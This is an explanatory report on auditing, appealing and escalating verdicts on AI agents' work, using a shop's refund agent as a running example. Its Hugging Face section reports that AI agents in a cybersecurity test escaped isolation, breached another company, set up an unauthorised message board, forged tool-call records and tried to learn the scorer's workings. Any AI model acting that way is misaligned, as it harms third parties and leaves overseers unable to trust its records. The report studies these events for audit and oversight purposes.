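| What changed | The curve-fitting calculation | 135 problems corrected and 12 removed |
| What stayed the same | The tasks and the attempts | The other problems |
| How readers can identify new figures | A dated entry in the update log | "v2" in the benchmark's name and citation |
| How readers can find old figures | A chart of original and corrected values for every model | A link to version 1 |

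Epoch's label is the clearer of the two. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists the correction by date and links to the code and raw data, but the label "Time Horizon 1.1" covers figures from both before and after the correction. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) introduced that label in January, when it enlarged the set of tasks from 170 to 228. Anyone who quotes a 1.1 figure from early 2026 therefore also needs to give its date. A separate version number for the analysis would have made the date unnecessary.

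Scores from different versions of FrontierMath aren't directly comparable. Tier 4 went from 50 problems to 43. A model that had solved 20 of the original 50 would have scored 40%. If it had failed all seven removed problems, and the corrections changed none of its other results, the same 20 solutions would now give it 46.5%.

If only the answer key was wrong, the tester can regrade the saved answers against the new key. If the wording of the problem was wrong, the model has to try again, because its saved answer was to a different question. Similarly, the shop can recheck a correct refund against a corrected status word, but if the contract named the wrong charge, the agent needs a new task.

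## How an auditor uses the records

In November, the customer with order 5127 writes that her £80 never arrived. The shop's records show a completed refund and a pass. The shop gives the case to an auditor who works outside the payments team and had no part in writing the contract or the verifier.

### An audit of one refund

The auditor first turns the complaint into questions that evidence can settle: whether the agent met version 1 of the contract, whether the verifier's pass was justified, and whether the customer got her money. The auditor can answer the first two using the shop's records and information from the payment service. The last may require information from her bank.

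Next, the auditor confirms that the log is intact by recomputing the hash chain and comparing its final hash with the outside witness's copy. The attempts run from 5127-R1 to 5127-R2 without a gap, and each session's closing entry gives the right count. If the hashes had differed, the auditor would have had to rely on records from outside the shop.

An intact log can still omit an action, so the auditor queries the payment service directly for every refund made under the agent's credential that Friday. The auditor doesn't rely on an export from the payments team because it could leave something out. The service lists one refund for order 5127, for £80.00 at 15:03, which matches the log.

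The auditor can read both attempts in this case in full, without sampling. Because the same fault may affect other customers, the auditor also draws a random sample of refunds that the same version of the verifier passed.

The auditor then reruns the verifier on the evidence saved on Friday, and the refund passes again. The rerun has to use the saved copy. Rhodes and Kang explain that tool calls in a replay should read captured replies because live sources may have changed. In their example, an agent looks up two weeks of share prices, and nobody can replay the task without the saved price data.

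A matching rerun shows only that the program is consistent. The auditor checks whether it was right by comparing the saved evidence with each condition of the contract by hand, and the result is still a pass.

Lineage then shows that the refund relied on charge record 5127-B and policy version 3, which was still in force at 15:03.

Finally, the auditor looks at what happened after the verdict. The following Tuesday, the payment service recorded that the bank had returned the £80 because the customer had cancelled her card. Nobody had linked that entry to the refund contract, so nobody acted on it.

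The agent met the contract and the verifier was right to pass the work, but the shop still owes the customer £80. The auditor keeps the verdict, asks the shop to open a new task to pay her another way, and recommends that the shop alert the refunds manager whenever a payment is returned.

### Auditing a task, a population or a verifier

This audit explains one refund, but an auditor would need different evidence to assess the shop's other refunds or to estimate how often the verifier is wrong.

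| What the auditor examines | Question | Evidence | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| One task | Did this refund meet its contract? | Every record of the task | How often refunds go wrong |
| A population of tasks | What share of passed refunds should have failed? | A random sample of passes | Whether a refund outside the sample was sound |
| The verifier | How often does it pass bad work or reject good work? | Random samples of passes and rejections, plus test cases with known answers | Whether the contract asks for the right things |

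The auditor needs a complete list of tasks to sample from. This list should come from the contracts the shop issued, reconciled with the payment service, because a list of tasks that the agent reported as complete would leave out most of the problem cases. The auditor should choose the sample after the shop has sealed the log, so that nobody can alter the records of the chosen cases first.

The auditor has to check each item in the sample more thoroughly than the verifier did. If both check only the amount of a refund, for example, they will miss that it went to the wrong card.

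### What a clean sample proves

Suppose the auditor checks 100 randomly chosen passes and finds no false pass. The true rate may still be above zero. If *p* is the share of all passes that are false, the chance that *n* random checks find none is:

P(no false pass found) = (1 − *p*)^*n*

The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For *n* = 100, the bound is 2.95%. If the rate were any higher, a sample of 100 would be clean less than one time in 20. The bound is approximately 3/*n*, so the auditor needs about 300 clean checks to lower it to 1%, and about 3,000 to lower it to 0.1%.

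The size of the population hardly affects the bound. A clean sample of 100 gives much the same result for 10,000 refunds as for ten million. But the sample has to be random. The formula doesn't apply if the payments team picks 100 refunds it remembers as straightforward.

### Sampling risky work more heavily

A false pass on a £900 refund costs more than one on a £5 refund, so an auditor will usually want to check more of the large ones. The auditor can divide the passes into groups, called strata, and draw a separate random sample from each. If the shop has 10,000 passes, for example, one stratum might hold the 1,000 that are high-risk because the amount was large or the agent had failed several times before passing.

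| Group | Passes | Checked | False passes found | Estimated false passes in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk | 9,000 | 100 | 2 | 180 |
| High-risk | 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 100 |
| Total | 10,000 | 200 | 12 | 280 |

The estimate is 280 in 10,000, or 2.8%. Somebody who pooled the samples would divide 12 by 200 and get 6%, which is more than twice as high. High-risk refunds make up half of the sample but only a tenth of the population, so each group's rate has to count in proportion to its real size:

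overall rate = (9,000/10,000) × 2% + (1,000/10,000) × 10% = 2.8%

Checking more refunds in the same proportions wouldn't correct the pooled figure. If the two groups' true rates are 2% and 10%, the pooled figure would converge on 6%.

The 2.8% is a rough estimate, with a 95% interval of about 1 to 7%. Most of that uncertainty comes from the low-risk group, because the rate for its 9,000 refunds is estimated from two false passes in a sample of 100. An auditor who mainly wants a precise overall rate should therefore check more low-risk refunds.

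The group with fewer errors may still cost the shop more. If a false pass costs £20 in the low-risk group and £500 in the high-risk group, the 180 low-risk errors cost £3,600 and the 100 high-risk errors cost £50,000. The auditor should decide whether the number of errors or their cost matters more before dividing up the checks.

### Rejected and abandoned attempts

A sample of passes can't reveal good work that the verifier rejected, and it gives a poor idea of how strict the verifier is. Suppose the verifier rejected another 1,000 attempts in the same period. The auditor checks 100 of them and finds that 15 met the contract, which suggests that about 150 of the 1,000 rejections were wrong.

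The bad work then comes to 1,130 attempts, of which the verifier caught 850 and passed 280. So it let through about a quarter of the bad work (280/1,130), even though only 2.8% of its passes were wrong. It looked reliable because the agent usually did the job properly. To calculate the share of bad work that got through, an auditor needs records of the rejected attempts as well as the passes.

An auditor should sample abandoned attempts separately because they never received a verdict, and some may have moved money. If the audit ignores them, a team can also improve its figures by stopping attempts that are about to fail. The audit should include undetermined verdicts for the same reason.

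An auditor may also need to see the failed attempts that came before a pass. In a test by Salas, an agent working on a supplier approval claimed to have finished a data-processing agreement without the required evidence. A workflow that trusted the agent accepted the claim in all three runs. A governed workflow recorded the failed attempt, requested the missing evidence, and closed the task only after a retry passed an independent check. An auditor who sampled only the final passes would miss the agent's earlier unsupported claim.

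The auditor can draw contracts at random and read every attempt under each one. If the auditor draws attempts at random instead, a task that took five attempts is five times as likely to come up as a task that took one.

Random samples contain few rare errors, so the auditor should also test the verifier on cases already known to be good or bad. There is no standard test for the audit as a whole. Wang and colleagues catalogued 26 benchmarks and datasets and found none that evaluates the complete chain of provenance. An organization will therefore have to plant wrong figures itself to find out whether its auditors would trace them to their source.

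### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym escaped their isolation and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to a research model used only inside OpenAI.

An outside party's records mattered early on. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI learned it was responsible for the attack only when it contacted Hugging Face after an internal investigation.

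On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report, and three outside investigators published their own. Two were from METR and one was from Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days of work at OpenAI's premises. They answered seven agreed questions about what had happened and did not judge OpenAI against set criteria, so their work was closer to an investigation than to an audit in NIST's sense, but they used the records in much the same way as an auditor would.

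The auditors' two main sources were a copy of a message board that the agents had set up without permission and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers. They could request more data but could not search OpenAI's systems, and they could not question the main model, which OpenAI had made inaccessible after the incident.

OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. A set chosen that way can't show how many agents used the board but stayed out of the attack. OpenAI later added an overlapping set of 1,196 transcripts, selected by searching for any contact with the main board.

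To test whether the transcripts were complete, the investigators drew 100 random messages from the board and looked for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their set had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages. But most transcripts had small gaps, so they estimated that the transcripts captured a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

The counts are fairly reliable. About 1,200 agents took part in the board and sent over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Even a simple total needed some interpretation, because the agents had split files into fragments and the investigators had to reassemble 1.2 million entries before counting anything.

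Figures about intentions depended much more on how they were defined. Under a strict standard, at least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts. Earlier estimates, which used a looser standard and included some other kinds of tampering, were around 50%.

Some agents had tampered with the records. A search found 96 transcripts, about 7%, that contained a false record of a tool call. All the cases the investigators saw were small, obvious tests. But the search had missed some known examples, and well-made forgeries would be harder to find. OpenAI didn't copy the message board until 20 July, after agents had gained access that might have let them edit it. The investigators think major edits were unlikely but can't rule them out. If an outside witness had received regular hashes of the board, the investigators could have checked whether earlier messages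 had changed.

The hardest question was why the models carried out the attack. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they had been looking for answers that would let them pass the test, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer". The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers the test expected, but they believed a scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify answers obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI ran no such check.

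This conclusion is still an inference, but it is stronger than one based on written reasoning alone, because the agents' messages and the work they assigned one another also fit it. The investigators don't know why a large group of agents all stopped around the start of 12 July.

Much of the uncertainty came from the method of analysis. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, too much for three people to read, so the investigators had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. Those agents overlooked a large amount of data for one chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about, which could make its conduct look more innocent than it was.

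About 5% of the agents involved in the incident were running GPT-5.6 Sol, which the investigators also used to analyze it. They noticed no lies in its analysis but weren't confident they would have caught them. They spent around $400,000 worth of computing credits and say they couldn't have done the job in the time available without AI help. An organization that uses a model to audit its agents should probably choose a different model from the one that did the work, and have a person check a random sample of its findings, including cases where it found nothing wrong.

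### Independence, access and competence

Wijk and colleagues accepted computing credits from OpenAI but no payment. OpenAI influenced what they could examine and publish. It set the dates, 26 June to 13 July, and added one of the seven questions. It could also redact non-public information, and it limited them to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning.

The investigators stated that their report noted every OpenAI redaction important to their conclusions. They also acknowledged that, while drafting, they had considered whether a harsh report would discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. They stand by their conclusions, and disclosing this concern makes the report more credible. But an institution can't rely on every investigator being so frank, and it is safer if the company under examination doesn't control the investigation's scope.

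A narrow scope leaves some of the company's claims unchecked. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) claims that the guardrails in its products would have detected the incident, but the investigators' scope did not include the effectiveness of safeguards. It also did not include OpenAI's own handling of the incident, which was important because OpenAI's report shows that the company had missed or failed to act on several warning signs, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) recounts.

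METR has proposed a broader kind of investigation that would also trace misbehaviour back to its causes in training and test whether the planned fixes would work. Such an investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

The shop can apply the same standards on a small scale. Its auditor shouldn't report to the payments manager or receive a bonus that depends on the findings. The auditor needs direct, read-only access to the log, the payment service and the stored originals. The auditor also needs to know enough about AI agents to recognise that a tool result could be forged, and enough about card payments to know that a bank can return a refund. This may take two people.

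### What the law requires

Few laws deal with records of individual AI tasks, and the EU's AI Act comes closest. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can trace how they operated. Article 19 requires providers, the companies that develop such systems or put their name on them, to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Article 26 places a similar duty on deployers, the organisations that use the systems.

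These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the rules for high-risk systems, as *The National Law Review* reported that month. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices.

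An event log under Article 12 would contain part of an attempt record. The three articles don't require a task contract, a verifier's verdict or links from an output to its sources. A shop's refund agent would probably not count as high-risk.

SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires large frontier developers to commission an independent audit every year from 2028. A large frontier developer has annual revenue above $500 million and trains models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the audit rule as the main departure from similar laws in California and New York.

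The Act has rules for each of the three qualities an auditor needs:

- **Independence:** neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the results.
- **Access:** the auditor may see all materials reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents, but the developer may require on-site review and restrict copying.
- **Competence:** the auditor must have experience of working with people who have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models.

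The developer must publish the audit report with appropriate redactions and keep the full version for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to see the full version.

An Illinois audit examines whether the developer complies with the Act's safety requirements and whether its internal controls work. The audit provisions don't require developers to keep records of individual tasks, and an auditor's right to see all necessary materials is of little use if nobody made those records.

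California's AB 1405, which became law on 9 September 2026, regulates AI auditors. According to the legislative summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must set up a public registry by 1 January 2029, and from that date nobody may sell or carry out a covered AI audit without registering. Auditors must give the audited company a signed report and avoid interests that could impair their independence. An earlier version of the bill barred them from taking a job with the company for 12 months after an audit, but the summary of the final law mentions only a ban on seeking a job there during the audit.

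Governor Newsom signed a companion law, SB 813, on the same day. CIO Dive reports that it sets out how outside organisations can assess AI systems for compliance with state law.

| Law | Whom it binds | Does it require records of tasks? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | In part: automatic event logs, kept for at least six months |
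| Illinois SB 315, audit provisions | Large frontier developers | No: an annual audit report on compliance and internal controls |
| California AB 1405 | People who sell or carry out covered AI audits | No: a signed report to the audited company |

Industry rules may require more. Rhodes and Kang cite the 2026 oversight report from FINRA, which supervises US brokers. The report discusses supervision and record-keeping for AI agents that carry out multi-step tasks. Brokers already have to keep business records, whether or not an AI agent did the work.

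ISO and IEC have been developing a standard for AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, which was a draft in 2025. Anyone who wants to cite it in a contract should check its current status in ISO's catalogue. Compliance with such standards is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it, so for now an organization that wants all four records will mostly have to require them itself.

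## Appealing a verdict

An audit catches a wrong verdict only if its sample includes the case, and often does so months later. An appeal starts when somebody affected by a particular verdict asks for a second look. People need this option because verifiers reject good work as well as pass bad work.

### How often checks reject good work

The best evidence comes from coding benchmarks, where anyone can reread the tests. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) recounts that OpenAI audited 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject working solutions. OpenAI had picked those 138 because its o3 model often failed them, so the rate doesn't apply to the other 362 problems. The faulty problems still make up at least 16% of the benchmark.

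In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor, were broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of them broken, and software engineers judged 249 broken in a separate review. Some of the broken tasks had tests that checked too little and let bad work pass, so the 30% is not a rate of false rejections. OpenAI withdrew its earlier advice to use the benchmark.

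Aggarwal and Hu looked only for tests that are too strict. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol read each task's description and tests and judged whether every reasonable correct solution would pass. One task asked for a date field that doesn't crash when somebody enters an enormous year, but the test also required the program to return exactly "0-0-0", which the description never mentioned. The method flagged a task only if both models judged its tests too strict. On tasks whose status was already known, it flagged 89% of the over-strict ones and 4% of the sound ones. It flagged 23% of SWE-bench Verified tasks and 35% of public SWE-bench Pro tasks.

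They then had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the flagged tests in SWE-bench Verified. Each loosened test still had to reject the unrepaired program and accept both the human-written fix and the agents' patches that had passed before. The researchers used these tests to regrade previously rejected patches from the benchmark's 30 highest-scoring entries. As a control, they did the same with tasks that neither model had flagged.

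| Tasks | Instruction to the model that loosened the tests | Rejected patches | Share that then passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 108 flagged | Loosen what the judges criticised, or decline | 2,186 | 61% |
| 108 flagged | Loosen anything too strict, or decline, without seeing the criticism | 2,186 | 49% |
| 79 not flagged | Loosen anything too strict, or decline, without seeing any criticism | 417 | 0% (it declined every time) |
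| 79 not flagged | Loosen one requirement, although reviewers found the tests sound | 417 | 29% |

The 29% shows that a looser test lets more work through whether or not the work is good. Most of those passes came from five tasks, and in four of them the patches that the researchers inspected fixed the reported problem but missed a related case. So the 61% is an upper limit on how much of the rejected work was correct. The 0% is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the model that did not loosen those tests was one of the two judges that had already cleared them.

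Verifiers also reject correct work in customer service. In *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026), a verifier rejected 83 of 137 incorrect retail runs and 16 of 92 correct ones, so about one in six of its rejections was wrong.

### Who may appeal, and on what grounds

Suppose the shop rents its refund agent from a supplier and pays for each refund that passes. The supplier will challenge failures because they cost it money, while the shop is more likely to challenge a pass. The customer may challenge either verdict, since she wants her £80 and has no stake in the verifier's reputation.

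The customer has the least evidence. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026), a review of agent systems, points out that people affected by an agent's action may have no access to its trace, and finds few systems that connect a challenge to the record of the action. The shop should therefore accept an appeal that says only "my money hasn't arrived" and look up the records itself.

An appeal needs a ground, because each kind of mistake calls for a different remedy.

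| Ground | Example | Remedy if the appeal succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong evidence | The verifier read an out-of-date ledger | A new verdict on the right evidence |
| Misapplied contract | The contract accepts any completed refund, but the verifier looked only for card refunds | A repaired verifier and a new verdict |
| Unfair contract | The contract required a message template that the agent never received | A decision on payment, and a new contract version for later work |
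| Changed rule | The verifier applied version 2 to a refund made under version 1 | A new verdict under version 1 |

The unfair contract is different because the verdict was correct under the terms as written. If the reviewer changed the verdict to a pass, the record would falsely show that the agent had used the template. The shop can still pay the supplier without changing the verdict.

*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) gives examples of the first two grounds. Its system checks agents' actions against fixed rules and raised false alarms in 22 test runs. In 15 of them, the user had approved a recipient in ordinary text, but the system checked only its list of approved recipients. In another run, a rule required the agent to verify something before a destructive action. The agent did so, but the system raised an alarm because it recognised only one form of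 verification.

In one of those 15 runs, the agent had sent money to the placeholder "UNKNOWN_IBAN" instead of an account number. An appeal could have shown that the system ignored the user's approval, but the payment would still have been wrong. A reviewer should therefore recheck the whole contract, not only the point in dispute.

### A procedure for appeals

The time limit should run from when the person receives the verdict and its reasons. Thirty days is reasonable for a supplier. A customer may need longer, because she might not discover the problem until her next bank statement arrives. If somebody appeals, the shop has to keep the evidence until the appeal is over.

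When an appeal arrives, the shop preserves the log, the saved evidence and the work. An agent that is told only that its work is wrong may damage work that was correct. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) studies how agents do this when wrongly told they made a mistake, and an agent in Ning's study did it after a faulty rejection. The agent should not try again until someone decides the appeal, unless waiting would harm the customer.

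The reviewer must be someone who didn't make the first decision or write the verifier. Zhang and colleagues' verification system has a similar separation. A fresh session of the model reads both investigators' findings, but not their conversations, and may uphold a finding, overturn it or leave it unresolved. An appeal needs the same three outcomes. For refunds, though, a person with direct access to the payment service would be a more independent reviewer than another session of the same model.

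The outcome should state the ground, the evidence and the reason in terms the person who appealed can check. *Distance from the Truth* (2026), which is about how financial firms vet merchants, recommends keeping the original decision on record and adding the corrected evidence, the reason and the new outcome after it. It also recommends restricting use of a fact while somebody credibly disputes it. For the shop, that would mean not counting a disputed failure against the supplier until the appeal is over.

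Finally, the shop looks for other cases with the same fault. Most people who receive a wrong verdict won't appeal, often because they don't know about the fault.

### A refund that the verifier missed

Suppose the shop's verifier reads a copy of the payment service's ledger that refreshes every 15 minutes, rather than querying the service directly. Another customer, with order 5188, is owed £80 by 17:00 on Friday.

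| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Friday 16:50 | The copy refreshes |
| Friday 16:54 | The payment service completes the £80 refund |
| Friday 17:00 | The verifier reads the copy, finds no refund and records a fail |
| Friday 17:05 | The copy refreshes again and now includes the refund |
| Monday 10:00 | The supplier appeals and sends the refund's identifier |

Let *t* be the time the refund completed, *d* the deadline, and *e* the latest time that the evidence covers. The refund was on time if *t* ≤ *d*, but the verifier could see it only if *t* ≤ *e*. It therefore misses every refund for which:

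*e* < *t* ≤ *d*

Here 16:50 < 16:54 ≤ 17:00. With evidence that stopped ten minutes before the deadline, the right verdict at 17:00 was undetermined.

The reviewer opens the saved evidence and finds that the copy was refreshed at 16:50. The reviewer then requests the refund's history from the payment service, because the current status would show "completed" on Monday even if the refund had completed at 17:20 on Friday. The history shows that the refund completed at 16:54, and the other conditions hold, so the reviewer records a pass beside the original fail.

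To find similar cases, the shop searches for every verdict where *e* was earlier than *d*. The search has to include passes, because no supplier would appeal a mistaken pass. The contract requires exactly one refund, and if the agent had sent one at 16:40 and another at 16:58, the copy would have shown only the first and the verifier would have passed the work.

The shop should also check what happened after each false fail. The recovery policy lets an agent start again after confirming that no refund exists. If the agent used the same copy to confirm this, it may have paid some customers twice.

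### Who wins if nobody acts

*A Contract-Centered Architecture for Scalable and Manageable Agentic Runtimes* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) sets rules for disputes between departments of a company that runs many agents. If two departments both claim a "skill", a packaged capability that agents can use, the declared owner of the recorded version decides until someone escalates the dispute. This rule settles who may interpret a contract, but not whether a particular refund met it.

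Tomašev and colleagues use financial stakes to handle disputes over individual results. The supplier of the work places a stake in escrow, where a third party or a program holds it until the outcome is settled. The work counts as successful unless the client challenges it within a set period and posts a matching bond. If an automatic check can't settle the dispute, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides whether the supplier gets the stake back. Errors discovered after the period ends still lower the supplier's reputation score.

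A client's silence therefore favours the supplier. *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) proposes the opposite in a draft standard for smart contracts, which are programs on the Ethereum blockchain that hold and pay out money automatically. A client locks up the payment, a supplier submits the work, and one named evaluator accepts or rejects it. If the evaluator has done neither when the job expires, anyone can trigger a full refund to the client. A rejection or refund is final, with no arbitration, and the client may name itself as the evaluator.

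So a supplier can do the work correctly and go unpaid because the evaluator was offline. In *SoK*, Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2026) ran the draft's escrow on a local test network with simple tasks that a program could check, and compared three ways of evaluating the work.

| Who can get the work accepted | Bad submissions paid, of 12 | Good submissions paid, of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator, at its own discretion | 12 | 8 |
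| The evaluator, using a program that checks the work | 0 | 8 |
| The supplier as well, by running the same program | 0 | 16 |

The researchers chose the conditions to provoke failures, so these rates should not be expected in real use. They do show that a more accurate check doesn't help a supplier who cannot get anyone to run it. The supplier also has to run the program before the job expires or the evaluator rejects the work.

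An evaluator's decision can be lost because its score is in the wrong format. In another test, Sun and colleagues passed models' judgements of 120 written answers through the same escrow under two rules for score format. Each rule produced 1,920 settlements. Under the strict rule, 232 of them ended in a refund because no usable decision arrived in time. When the researchers also accepted clear scores in the wrong format, 91 of those 232 became decisions, and 67 of the 91 led to the supplier being paid. Human raters had scored the answers in 40 of those 67 cases below the required standard, so many of the decisions were wrong even though they had been read correctly.

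In a forum discussion of the draft, also titled *ERC-8183*, one participant noted that an evaluator has no way to say "I cannot assess this job". An undetermined verdict would let the evaluator say so and send the job to another evaluator.

For refunds, the shop could use a program that settles simple disputes by querying the payment service and sends the rest to a reviewer. Requiring a bond makes less sense, because a customer who is already missing £80 shouldn't have to put up another £80 to appeal.

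### Legal rights to contest a decision

Three EU laws give some people a right to challenge or question an automated decision, whatever the institution's own procedure says.

| Law | Who can use it | What they can demand | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Individuals, when a solely automated decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them | Human intervention, a chance to give their view, and a way to contest the decision | Small decisions, and those in which a person has a real say, fall outside it |
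| AI Act, Article 86 | Individuals, when a decision based on a listed high-risk system significantly affects them | A clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | It gives no right to a new decision |
| Platform Work Directive, Article 11 | People who work through digital labour platforms | An explanation, a review and a reasoned written reply within two weeks | It covers only platform work |

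The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, generally forbids solely automated decisions of this kind. It makes exceptions if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if she explicitly consents, or if a law authorises it. The rights in the table apply to decisions made under the contract and consent exceptions. A law that authorises such decisions must provide its own safeguards.

A decision may still fall under Article 22 of the GDPR even if a person signs whatever the system recommends. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A decision about an £80 refund probably isn't significant enough to qualify, but refusing someone a loan would be. In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 with rules that allow more automated decisions but keep the right to contest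 them. The European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 in November 2025, so the current text is worth checking.

Article 86 of the AI Act applies only if the person believes the decision harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights, and only if no other EU law gives her the same right. It excludes systems that run critical infrastructure. It will probably be of little use until the Act's postponed rules for the systems it does cover begin to apply in December 2027.

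The Platform Work Directive comes closest to providing an appeal against a verdict. Suppose a delivery platform's software marks a delivery as never made and withholds the courier's pay. The courier can ask for a review even if a member of staff approved the decision, because this right covers decisions that software supports as well as those it makes alone. If the decision violated the courier's rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is impossible, offer compensation. EU countries have until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law.

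These rights belong to individuals. A company that supplies an agent has to negotiate its right of appeal in its contract with the shop.

### Wearing down a strict verifier

The main objection to appeals is that suppliers will keep filing them until a failure is overturned. Suppliers have a reason to appeal failures but none to report false passes, so if reviewers sometimes yield to repeated appeals, results will shift in the suppliers' favour even when the verifier was right.

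For example, the retail verifier made 99 rejections, of which 83 were right and 16 were wrong. Suppose the supplier appeals all 99, and a reviewer overturns 90% of the wrong rejections and mistakenly overturns 10% of the right ones. The table assumes that each further appeal goes to a new reviewer who decides independently.

| Appeals allowed per rejection | Good work recovered, of 16 | Bad work let through, of 83 |
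|---|---|---|
| One | About 14 | About 8 |
| Three | About 16 | About 22 |

The first appeal recovers more good work than bad. The next two add about two good results and 14 bad ones. The shop should therefore allow one appeal per verdict and accept another only if it includes evidence the first reviewer didn't have.

With these figures, and ignoring the cost of the review, even one appeal is worthwhile only if letting bad work through costs less than about 1.7 times as much as rejecting good work. A payment to the wrong account could easily cost more than that. A more accurate reviewer solves this problem. If the reviewer can query the payment service and wrongly overturns only 1% of correct rejections, fewer than one bad result gets through.

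Reviewers also need to be free to uphold a verdict. In Aggarwal and Hu's experiment, the model left all 79 sound sets of tests unchanged when it could decline, but when it was ordered to loosen something, it produced usable looser tests for 76 of them. A manager who expects reviewers to "find a solution" for an important supplier puts them under similar pressure.

A successful appeal should correct a verdict without loosening the contract for later work. A supplier that thinks a requirement is too strict can request a new version through change control. The shop should keep auditing random passes, because otherwise it will hear only about the verifier's false rejections.

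The shop could charge suppliers a fee for each appeal, refunded if they win, to discourage them from appealing every failure. Customers should be able to appeal for free. If the shop counts only overturned rejections against the people who run the verifier, they will start passing doubtful work. Sun and colleagues warn that penalising only wrongful approvals may have the opposite effect.

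## Escalating decisions to people

Unlike an appeal, which follows a verdict, an escalation happens while the decision is still open. An undetermined verdict can lead to escalation because nobody has yet established whether the work meets the contract.

### When to escalate

| Trigger | Refund example | What a person can add |
|---|---|---|
| Undetermined verdict | The payment service is down, so the verifier can't tell whether the refund went through | A phone call to the payment provider |
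| Exhausted retries | The contract allows three attempts, and all three have failed | A decision to pay the customer another way |
| Missing authority | Policy version 4 requires a manager's approval, and there is none on file | The approval, or a refusal |
| Conflicting evidence | The payment service lists two charges, but the bank says the second never went through | A judgement about which record to trust |
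| Irreversible action | The refund would go to an account from which the shop cannot recall money | A check before the money leaves |

When a task runs out of retries, Salas's system records it as escalated and doesn't accept the agent's last claim of completion. Claude Code, a commercial coding agent, has a similar limit in its auto mode, where a program checks each action and blocks risky ones. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the user has to approve actions by hand, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

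If an action is irreversible, it must be escalated before the agent's call leaves the system. Tallam identifies that point as the last moment when anyone can stop an action without having to undo it.

### Leaving escalation to the agent

An agent may fail to escalate a decision when it should. In Salas's Study 4, a language model made rulings from sets of policy documents. It proposed escalation in none of the 12 runs that lacked a required authority. A program enforcing a fixed rule forced escalation in all 12, and it did not escalate falsely in any of 120 complete runs.

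Those runs came from only a few cases. The 12 runs covered two cases, each tested with three random seeds and two ways of presenting the documents. The 120 runs covered 12 complete cases, each with five seeds and the same two presentations.

Salas wrote both the cases and the rules, and added the test on complete cases only after seeing that the rule caught the incomplete ones. The model was never given the rule, so its failure to escalate doesn't show that it would have ignored the rule if given it. In the later transfer test, which used records Salas had not written, the rule blocked every complete packet.

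Even on Salas's own cases, the rule could detect only missing required documents. The model's rulings exactly matched the expected ones in just 48 of the 120 complete runs, but the program flagged none of them because no required document was missing. A shop should therefore use fixed rules for conditions a program can check, such as a missing approval, and also let the agent and verifier escalate for other reasons.

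### What the person receives

Tallam's architecture has an "Escalate" operation that sends the agent's current state and an explanation to a chosen authority, which can be a person, an agent with more authority or an outside workflow. The definition doesn't specify what the explanation contains. A made-up explanation for a refund with conflicting evidence might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
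| Question | Should the shop refund £80.00 for order 5230? |
| Reason for escalation | The payment service lists two completed charges, but a bank notice says the second never went through |
| Contract | Refund contract for order 5230, version 2 |
| Proposed action and effect | Send £80.00 to the card that paid; if there was only one charge, the customer gets the goods for nothing |
| Evidence | Both charge records and the bank notice, with links to the originals |
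| Attempts so far | 5230-R1, stopped before the payment call |
| Reply needed by | Friday 16:30; if nobody replies, the agent sends no money and the case goes to the finance director |

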